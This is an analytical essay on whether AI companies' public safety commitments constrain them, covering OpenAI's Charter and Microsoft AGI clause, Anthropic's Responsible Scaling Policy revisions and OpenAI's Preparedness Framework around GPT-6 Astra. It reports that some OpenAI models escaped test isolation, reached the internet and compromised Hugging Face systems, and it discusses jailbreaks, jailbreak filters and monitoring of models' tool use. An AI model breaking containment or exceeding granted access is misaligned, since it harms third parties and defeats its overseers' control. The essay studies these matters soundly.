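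By September 2026 Altman was talking about a different sort of restraint. When Fortune's editor-in-chief asked him that month why he didn't meet the heads of Anthropic, SpaceX and Google DeepMind to agree on a safety plan, he replied, "I think that will happen" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). If all the companies slow down together, none has to let another take its place, so each gives up much less than it would by standing down. Even so, Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. AI executives have worried about American antitrust law in particular, and a company that stopped competing to help a rival might face the same difficulty.

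### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI also made an arrangement with Microsoft that depended on AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) writes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's board could decide whether that had happened. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft's executives had few reservations at the time because people in the industry thought AGI was a remote possibility.

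Willison traces how OpenAI and Microsoft kept rewriting the terms as the possibility of AGI became less remote. Under a 2023 agreement, which The Information described from documents given to investors, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

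The clause effectively ended on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published his principles. OpenAI (2026) announced the amended agreement in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap.

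| | Promise in the Charter | Clause in the Microsoft contract |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | a suitable rival is close to AGI | OpenAI has achieved AGI |
| Judge | none named | OpenAI's board, later checked by a panel |
| Effect on OpenAI of declaring the trigger met | it stops competing | it frees itself from obligations to Microsoft |
| Party with a contract to enforce | none | Microsoft |
| Position after April 2026 | still posted, absent from the new principles | ended by agreement |

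OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI too early under its contract with Microsoft, but under its Charter it stood to gain from never admitting that a rival was close. Microsoft could protect itself against an early declaration by negotiating a profit test and then a panel. The people the Charter was supposed to protect took no part in any negotiation, and nobody secured an equivalent panel for them. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to remove the AGI clause from the contract, but it could let the Charter promise lapse without asking anyone.

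Executives spoke more freely about AGI once the contract no longer depended on it. On 3 September 2026, 129 days after the amendment, Brockman said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and said of AGI, "for me personally, I do think we're there". The contract may have discouraged such remarks before, but he was also launching GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than any OpenAI had when it amended the agreement, and that could explain his remark just as well. Tech Trenches makes no claim about motive, and notes that OpenAI's launch materials didn't show that Astra met the Charter's definition of AGI. If Astra did meet it, no rival could build AGI before OpenAI, so the condition for standing down could never be met.

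### Did the promise change any choice?

OpenAI published the promise long before the choices in question, and keeping it would have required a very large sacrifice, so it passes the first two of the five tests. But no leading AI developer has stopped competing in order to help another, so OpenAI's conduct looks the same as that of similar companies that never made such a promise.

After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, it approached Amodei about merging with Anthropic, according to Palazzolo in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. The leadership crisis is enough to explain the approach. Although a merger could have been one way to carry out the promise, there is no sign that the board had judged Anthropic to be close to AGI.

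The best evidence that anyone inside OpenAI took the promise seriously is an account in The New Yorker of the company's dealings with Microsoft, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. According to the account, Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, ranked preserving the "merge-and-assist" clause as his first priority, then discovered that the deal gave Microsoft the power to block mergers. If the account is accurate, the promise influenced what one senior employee fought for, but OpenAI signed a contract that let an investor veto the most direct way of keeping it.

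Outsiders have had little success holding OpenAI to its early ideals. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company over what he called a betrayal of its founding vision. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that a federal judge dismissed his claims in 2026 after an advisory jury sided with the company. The case didn't depend on the promise to stop competing, and a rival trying to enforce that promise would have no contract to rely on.

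OpenAI is not known to have made any choice differently because of the promise. It has not clearly broken the promise either, since nobody has shown that the condition was ever met. Internal records might settle the matter if they showed that the board had estimated a rival's chances and compared them with the two-year test. OpenAI has published no such estimate, and the Charter did not require it to make one.

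## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the forecast that its limits were near

Anthropic made a more detailed promise than OpenAI did. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, it named capabilities that would make a model dangerous, described the safeguards they would require, and made an officer responsible for ensuring that staff followed the policy. There is good reason to think the policy changed what Anthropic built. But when its leaders came to think models might soon reach the next limits, the company rewrote the policy so that reaching them would no longer require it to stop.

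### Thresholds, safeguards and an implied pause

Anthropic tested its models for particular capabilities. Once a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to have certain safeguards in place, which it grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). By spring 2025, Anthropic had four main thresholds. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic then needed |
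|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | help people with basic technical training make such weapons | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft of the model |
| AI R&D-4 | do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own |
| CBRN-4 | substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | never fully defined, but widely understood to include security against state-backed hackers |
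| AI R&D-5 | dramatically speed up AI progress | the same |

Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. It would therefore have to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

The policy also required a kind of forecasting, because a model could pass a threshold between one round of tests and the next. Anthropic originally wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up short of the threshold. In its review of the first year, the company admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to provide that margin, and that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It had also finished one round of tests three days late. The company judged that these lapses posed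 minimal risk. In version 2, published in October 2024, it dropped the sixfold figure and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, bringing the rules closer to what it had been doing.

Version 2 also had a wider escape clause. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. The later condition is more likely to be met, because it is quite ordinary in a competitive industry for a rival to have a comparable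 model and weaker safeguards.

Many people still thought the promise was firm. One critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. Holden Karnofsky, who now works on the policy at Anthropic, accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

The best candidate for a binding effect in Anthropic's record is its activation of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky (2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*) believes the policy made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks on certain dangerous subjects than they would otherwise have been. (A jailbreak is a request phrased to get around a model's safeguards.) Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, which screen what users ask and what the model answers, largely because the policy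 had created pressure to make models resistant to jailbreaks.

Besides building the filters, engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with complaints about harmless requests that the filters had blocked, decided which customers deserved exemptions, and made sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and some had their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky says that without the policy, some would have done the work and others would not, and resistance to misuse would have been low because so many things had to go right.

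The case does fairly well on the five tests from the central-bank and accounting studies. Anthropic had published the policy long beforehand, and in October 2024 it described the ASL-3 safeguards it was planning, including the filters. Complying took staff time and annoyed customers. An insider says the policy made the difference, and he can explain how. But there is no good comparison group, because eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. A common cause is also plausible, since a company founded by people worried about catastrophe would probably have done something about biological weapons without the policy.

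Karnofsky has a personal stake in the policy. He helped invent this kind of policy, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on it, and led the 2026 rewrite that his post defends. The rewrite kept the practice of setting public goals but dropped the implied pause, so he has a reason to credit the company's success to the goals rather than to the threat of having to stop. But he also volunteers doubts that don't help his case. He is "pretty uncertain" whether jailbreak resistance was worth the effort, and concedes the researchers might have done something better with their time.

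His critic doubts the result itself. He estimates that anyone can jailbreak any current model with about ten hours' work, which would hardly slow a serious attempt to build a weapon. He also says he has spent only about five hours on the question and could be wrong. If he is right, the policy still changed what Anthropic did, but it improved safety much less than the effort suggests.

The policy's effect on security is harder to judge. Karnofsky says it led to faster growth in security capacity and much more work on limiting how quickly data can leave Anthropic's systems, which makes models harder to steal. But staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude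 all sophisticated insiders from the standard. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users jailbreaking a model, rather than from the few employees able to steal one. The argument is reasonable, but the amendment also made the standard easier to meet. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably meets the lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data.

Anthropic activated the safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It had not forecast that its model would help anyone build a weapon. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

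### Two years to the next thresholds

In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of models crossing the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect a model from state-backed hackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

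He cites RAND, an American research institute, which judged that its highest security level, SL5, is "currently not possible". But the security that Anthropic now recommends for the whole industry at these thresholds is roughly SL4. RAND's judgement therefore only partly supports his claim, which also depends on his own view of what Anthropic could manage in two years.

A forecast like this changes what a promise is worth to the company that made it. Let T be the probability that a model reaches the threshold before the required security is ready, P the cost of the pause that would follow, and R the cost of withdrawing the promise in advance. A company that weighs only these costs will withdraw if

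T × P > R.

Suppose a pause would cost $40 billion and withdrawal $5 billion (invented figures). If T is 10%, keeping the promise has an expected cost of $4 billion, so the company keeps it. If T rises to 50%, the expected cost is $20 billion, so the company withdraws. The decision changes only because the forecast does, since the model's danger and the public's reaction to withdrawal are the same in both cases.

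Karnofsky's own argument is about risk rather than money. He thinks some companies not far behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He also doesn't expect a pause to alarm governments into acting, because of what he calls the "grey zone", a possibly long period in which a developer can't show that its models are safe and can't convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that stopped during that period would look deluded. He also says the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and that he had been pushing for it since February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3.

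His argument still depends on the forecast. If Anthropic's leaders had expected these capabilities in 2040, they could have kept the promise and worked on security in the meantime. The promise was so burdensome because the date was near and the standard was also unattainable.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which no longer implied that the company would pause on its own. Its official reason was a collective action problem: if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Karnofsky, however, writes that he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He says that people at Anthropic give different accounts of what changed because they had understood the original policy differently.

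Karnofsky considered keeping the old text and using the escape clause when the time came, but decided against it. Staff would have been working to two incompatible plans, and he feared that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and that other developers would learn they could drop such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. He also thought a last-minute change would look worse than an early one. In the inequality, R rises as the threshold approaches, so a company that expects to withdraw has a reason to do it early.

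His critic reports having repeatedly told Anthropic employees beforehand that the company could not achieve security against state-backed hackers and would change the standard before having to meet it. He says nearly all of them dismissed this and said the company was on track.

### Pressure on the assessment

Under the old policy, Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky describes an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to say that safeguards were on track. Declaring that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 would have obliged the company to stop or slow down alone, and he saw little public benefit in that. He doesn't think Anthropic has "actually made unreasonable calls", but he felt the pressure and wished it weren't there.

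Outsiders can't check that statement from what Anthropic has published. The closest available test is AI R&D-4, where the penalty for crossing the threshold was lighter. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling it out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than their predecessor, Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy. The report suggests that Anthropic was willing to do extra work when it was unsure. But writing a report is a much smaller burden than pausing, so this is weak evidence of how Anthropic would have decided on AI R&D-5.

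Version 3.0 had a single threshold for automated research, and the company has redefined it twice since. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the speed, one year would bring two years' gains, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

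The July revision settled the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI, and AI's help brings it back to normal, research is going twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic says this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the forces slowing progress might go on cancelling out the help. That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, but it makes the threshold harder for outsiders to apply. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. That finding compares progress with research done without AI, so it doesn't show whether progress has doubled against its historical rate, which is the policy's test. Anthropic had by then told investors that it might reach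 the threshold soon, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which cites TechCrunch.

Declaring that a model has crossed the threshold now commits Anthropic to less, which should make an honest assessment easier. But the company still promises to delay development if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. As long as it believed it had a significant lead, it would then have to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. So it now has an incentive to conclude either that its model is below the threshold or that a competitor is close behind.

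### Goals, reports and reviewers

Anthropic mostly replaced the pause with an obligation to publish. It maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and says it will openly grade its progress. It also promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must issue a Risk Report on its public models and on internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already covered. The report has to explain why the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic concludes that the industry's risk is high and goes ahead partly because other developers' models pose risks anyway, it has to describe how it compares with those competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit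 Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case on misaligned models into eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic also has Claude, its own AI, review the assessment.

An outside review is required only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public report that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review. Karnofsky says Anthropic made the requirement so narrow because hardly anyone has experience with such reviews, and an unreasonable reviewer could do harm that the company would struggle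 to counter without revealing secrets.

Anthropic's dated goals are forecasts of its own conduct, like the interest-rate paths of New Zealand and Norway. Anthropic states its level of confidence in some of the goals. The table gives the results for six of them up to 19 October 2026, based on Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of former goals.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
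|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | met, with two projects |
| Report on customer data retention | 1 April 2026 | met on 29 March |
| First phase of a project on isolated networks | 15 May, moved to 30 September 2026 | broadly met by the later date, with little work on physical security |
| Prototype that traces outputs to a particular model | 30 September 2026 | met |
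| Systematic checks that Claude follows its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | partly met, then retired |
| Automated search for jailbreaks that outperforms outside hunters | 1 January 2027 | met on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak search is the clearest success. Anthropic compared its system with the best entries from people competing for rewards, on eight questions for each of three generations of its filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, and it took a day or two rather than weeks or months. Anthropic ran and judged the contest itself, but it had written down the standard in February, when it was only moderately confident of meeting it.

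Anthropic missed its goal on Claude's constitution, the document setting out how the model should behave, but never called the result a miss. It had promised to check its training data regularly and to try thoroughly to find holes in its arguments that the model was safe. It stopped running the check routinely because its existing reviews were already catching everything the check found. It did look for holes, but "not as extensively as we had intended", and it retired the goal 18 days after the deadline. Anthropic disclosed all of this, which is more than most companies would do.

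Anthropic says it moved the isolated-network deadline because it assigned staff to more general security improvements. If that is true, the change is consistent with its pledge to try to avoid weakening goals merely because it can't achieve them. After finishing the data-retention report, Anthropic decided not to set another dated goal because it expected other internal processes to advance the work well enough. By the company's own account, then, publishing a date affects only some of its work.

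In the version of the roadmap dated 19 October, Anthropic (2026) also considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have achieved most of its goals by then, but its broadest security goal, a long list of improvements meant to protect its models and their training, has a target date of 1 July 2027. If the early date proves right, its systems will have this ability months before the security work is due to be finished.

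### Whether public goals are enough

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but came to like it more as they studied it. They think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since breaking that promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about its constraints to a promise it wouldn't keep. They value the Risk Reports, particularly because they cover internal models.

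They also complain that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", and suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals. Karnofsky replies that committing now to later outside review gives the company a reason to practise and gives potential reviewers a reason to expect work. In October 2026 Anthropic went further than the policy required and agreed to let METR independently assess its models and safety practices.

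Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he found "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. He saw the most value in the regular reports, the roadmap, and the need for approval from executives, the board and the trust before big advances.

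Karnofsky concedes much of this. He says that nothing in the text forces a company to write a good report, but that outsiders can compare the reports companies publish, and employees who care about safety will do more than the text requires. That is plausible for Anthropic, which has many such employees. Relying on such employees offers less protection if they leave, or if another company copies the policy without having any.

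Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, listed version 3.0 among the reasons to doubt what the company stands for. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, including very aggressive filtering of biological questions and a delay to the model Mythos. Mowshowitz agreed that these had cost the company a good deal. Karnofsky credits the filtering to the old policy.

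### A delay without a promise

The public commitment probably did bind Anthropic on jailbreaks, where the target was difficult but achievable. The forecast about the next thresholds had the opposite effect, since it gave the company a reason to remove a constraint before it became burdensome. If Karnofsky's post was the forecast's first public appearance, publishing it can't have caused the decision, because he posted it on the day the new policy came out. The leaders' belief that the thresholds were near more likely caused both the statement and the rewrite.

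Nine months after dropping the implied pause, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and safeguards. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

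A company can evidently slow down without having promised to. But Amodei had publicly called for slower development in September, so continuing at full speed would have been embarrassing, and the delay doesn't clearly show what Anthropic would have done if it had said nothing. The delay was also far shorter than the pause, possibly of several years, that Karnofsky thought the old policy would have required, and a company willing to wait six weeks might still refuse to wait two years.

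Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says in the same passage that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This is also a conditional commitment, but he attaches no threshold or test to it, and only Anthropic can say when its beliefs have changed.

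## OpenAI's warnings that its next models would be dangerous

OpenAI has a safety policy much like Anthropic's, called the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September 2026 it announced that a model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the framework's top level of danger, and two days later it began releasing the model. Since mid-2025 OpenAI had warned the public three times that its models were approaching a dangerous level, and each time it later treated a model as having reached that level. The warnings may not have caused the precautions that followed, because the framework called for most of those precautions anyway, and OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems a few weeks before Astra's results came in.

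### What High and Critical require

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities that could cause "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates a capability High if it makes an existing route to such harm much easier, and Critical if it opens a route that has no precedent.

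| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | gives someone with basic technical training real help in making a known weapon | helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |

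OpenAI must protect a High model from theft during development, and before releasing it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" good enough for a Critical model. In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified any such safeguards or controls. It gave detailed examples for High only, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

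A Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the tests and recommends what to do. It uses "holistic judgment", so a test score alone doesn't determine a model's level. The chief executive or someone he designates then makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

### When a forecast counts

Forecasts had more force in the first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The words "(or are forecasted to reach)" appeared in its rules on deployment and development as well as in the security rule mentioned earlier. If OpenAI forecast that a model would reach High, it had to have measures ready to bring the risk down to Medium, or else not deploy the model. If it forecast Critical, it had to have measures that would bring the risk down to High before it made the model more capable. The measures were due by the time the model reached the forecast level, so a forecast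 gave the engineers some notice.

An example at the end of the document is stricter. In it, staff discover a better way of prompting models and project that a model still in training will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. Once the advisory group and the chief executive accept the projection, OpenAI stops training that model until it has suitable measures.

In 2025 OpenAI removed the phrase "forecasted to reach" from its rules for High capability. If a system "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", the company now promises only to start work on safeguards, whereas in 2023 it promised to finish them in time. It kept the phrase for the higher level, Critical, and still requires extra safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach Critical capability". Neither version specifies a probability, so OpenAI can decide whether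 a 20% chance of reaching a level counts as a forecast.

OpenAI loosened some parts of its framework but made one cybersecurity rule stricter. In the 2023 version, a model counted as Critical if it could exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", an almost impossible standard, or if it could plan and execute new kinds of attack. In the 2025 version, OpenAI replaced "all software projects" with "many hardened real-world critical systems", which made it easier for a model such as Astra to qualify.

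In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, but said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. That August, after Astra's first results, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. It had expected to update the framework before classifying Astra, but apparently used the April 2025 version.

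### Two warnings about the High level

OpenAI's first warning concerned biology. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's models were approaching the High level in June 2025, and the company set out plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and tighten security. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web for its user, as High. It did so as a precaution, because its tests hadn't clearly shown that the model had reached that level but OpenAI couldn't rule it out.

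OpenAI's second warning, in late 2025, was about cybersecurity. In February 2026 it treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in that field, again as a precaution.

| Field | Public warning | Model | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | June 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High as a precaution, July 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | late 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High as a precaution, February 2026 |
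| Cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, 1 September 2026 |

In the first two cases, the tests left OpenAI unsure, and once it treated the model as High, the framework determined what it had to do. The warnings probably added little. ChatGPT agent was released only about a month after the biology warning, which is hardly enough time to build and test misuse filters and new security from scratch. OpenAI must have begun much of that work earlier because of an internal forecast. The framework required it to begin once a model looked likely to cross the threshold, whether or not it told the public. Anthropic had also activated its ASL-3 safeguards against similar dangers two months before ChatGPT agent's release, without any warning from OpenAI to live up to.

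Publishing the warnings may still have affected how OpenAI read its tests. If a company has just said publicly that it expects a High rating, its assessors will find it awkward to dismiss an ambiguous result, and outsiders will ask why the next model isn't rated High. A forecast could constrain a developer in this way without anyone citing it. But nothing OpenAI has published shows that its advisers would have reached a different conclusion without the warnings.

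### Astra in August 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations and some expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, including isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model acted as an agent, and said government agencies and safety organisations would test the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI hadn't yet classified Astra as Critical.

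Astra already existed, so OpenAI was reporting an early test result more than making a prediction. It began releasing the model 27 days after the warning, whereas the staff in the 2023 example had six months' notice.

OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that further evaluations had led the company to believe the model met the Critical standard, given suitable tools and access. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that experts testing Astra had seen it find unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and build working exploits for them. Those results would probably have justified the designation even if OpenAI had announced nothing in August. The August finding mattered mostly because it brought in extra precautions 25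 days before the designation.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It first limited access to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) quotes the company as saying that paying ChatGPT users would get the model "over the coming days". The strongest cyber functions remained restricted after that.

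### The attack on Hugging Face

Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* reports that some OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them during a test of their hacking ability in July 2026. The models reached the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra wasn't involved.

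Any company would tighten security after such an attack, with or without a framework, so the attack is a serious rival explanation for what OpenAI did in August. It also revealed a weakness that OpenAI's earlier designations hadn't fixed. The company had evidently protected its products better than its own research systems. For a High model in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment". The attack came out of a test, and OpenAI later said that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

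*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 18 August, makes it possible to trace some of the precautions to one cause or the other.

| Precaution | Cause, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Pausing research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | the attack |
| Strictest security for all work with Astra | the finding of 7 August |
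| Monitoring all use of Astra with tools | the finding of 7 August |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release | both, along with rapid progress in research |
| Holding back the largest planned training run | both, along with rapid progress in research |

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and it gives models much of their skill with tools. The two-week pause covered OpenAI's latest models, not only Astra, which is more consistent with a response to the attack than with a response to a finding about one model. Axios also reported that OpenAI paused some frontier training, including work related to Astra, after the attack. It is impossible to tell from OpenAI's explanation how much of the two weeks was due to each cause.

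The monitoring rules are more informative. OpenAI required monitoring whenever it trained or evaluated a model with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. After 7 August, it also required monitoring for every other use of tools by one model, Astra. Both rules came within weeks of the same attack, so the attack doesn't easily explain why only Astra got the extra one. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If staff were running Astra on a hypothetical 1,000 chips, the extra rule would require about 200 more.

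Astra was also the more capable model, and a careful company might have watched it more closely without any framework. Even if the framework led to the closer monitoring, the public announcement may not have contributed. OpenAI's staff learned what Astra could do before the public did, and their duty to protect a model forecast to become Critical applied whether or not the company published the forecast. Publication did make the forecast harder to abandon, because if OpenAI had released Astra in September as an ordinary High model, it would have had to explain why the danger it announced in August no longer applied.

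### Why OpenAI could still release Astra

Neither version of the framework permanently bars a dangerous model from release. OpenAI has to reduce the risk sufficiently, and limits on access can count towards that. In 2023 it wrote that restricting deployment to trusted parties could be an effective mitigation, and in 2025 it listed "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a High model. It could therefore rate Astra Critical and still sell it to ordinary users without the most dangerous functions.

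Some invented figures show why a designation may change how a company releases a model without stopping the release. Suppose Astra would earn OpenAI $10 billion with every function open to everyone, $9 billion with the cyber functions restricted, and nothing if unreleased, and that openly defying the framework would cost $3 billion in lost trust and legal trouble. OpenAI would restrict the functions, because that would cost only $1 billion. If the framework had banned the release, complying would have cost $10 billion, and a company thinking only of money would have defied it. In the terms used earlier, k is $3 billion in both cases, while g is $1 billion in the first and $10 billion in the second.

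OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix weaknesses in their own systems. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI Astra* reported that the safeguards would also flag some harmless tasks by ordinary users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and that these tasks could then slow down, pause or stop.

Because a Critical rating didn't rule out a release, OpenAI also had less reason to avoid giving one. Anthropic's staff had faced much more pressure over their assessment, since their old policy implied that the company might have to stop for years. OpenAI's riskiest rule was about halting development, and the timing of its announcements softened the rule's effect. Until 1 September, OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical. When it said that Astra was Critical, it also said that its safeguards were good enough for release.

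### Whether the safeguards were good enough

OpenAI said it believed that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm under the framework. It is less clear whether the company followed the rule on halting development, because some training and evaluation of Astra continued in August. OpenAI could argue that it had by then specified stricter security and paused whatever fell short, including what it called "a significant number of workloads", and that would be a reasonable reading of the text. But the company wrote the new requirements itself, in a few weeks, for a model it was eager to release, and the 2025 framework does not describe a Critical standard to check them against.

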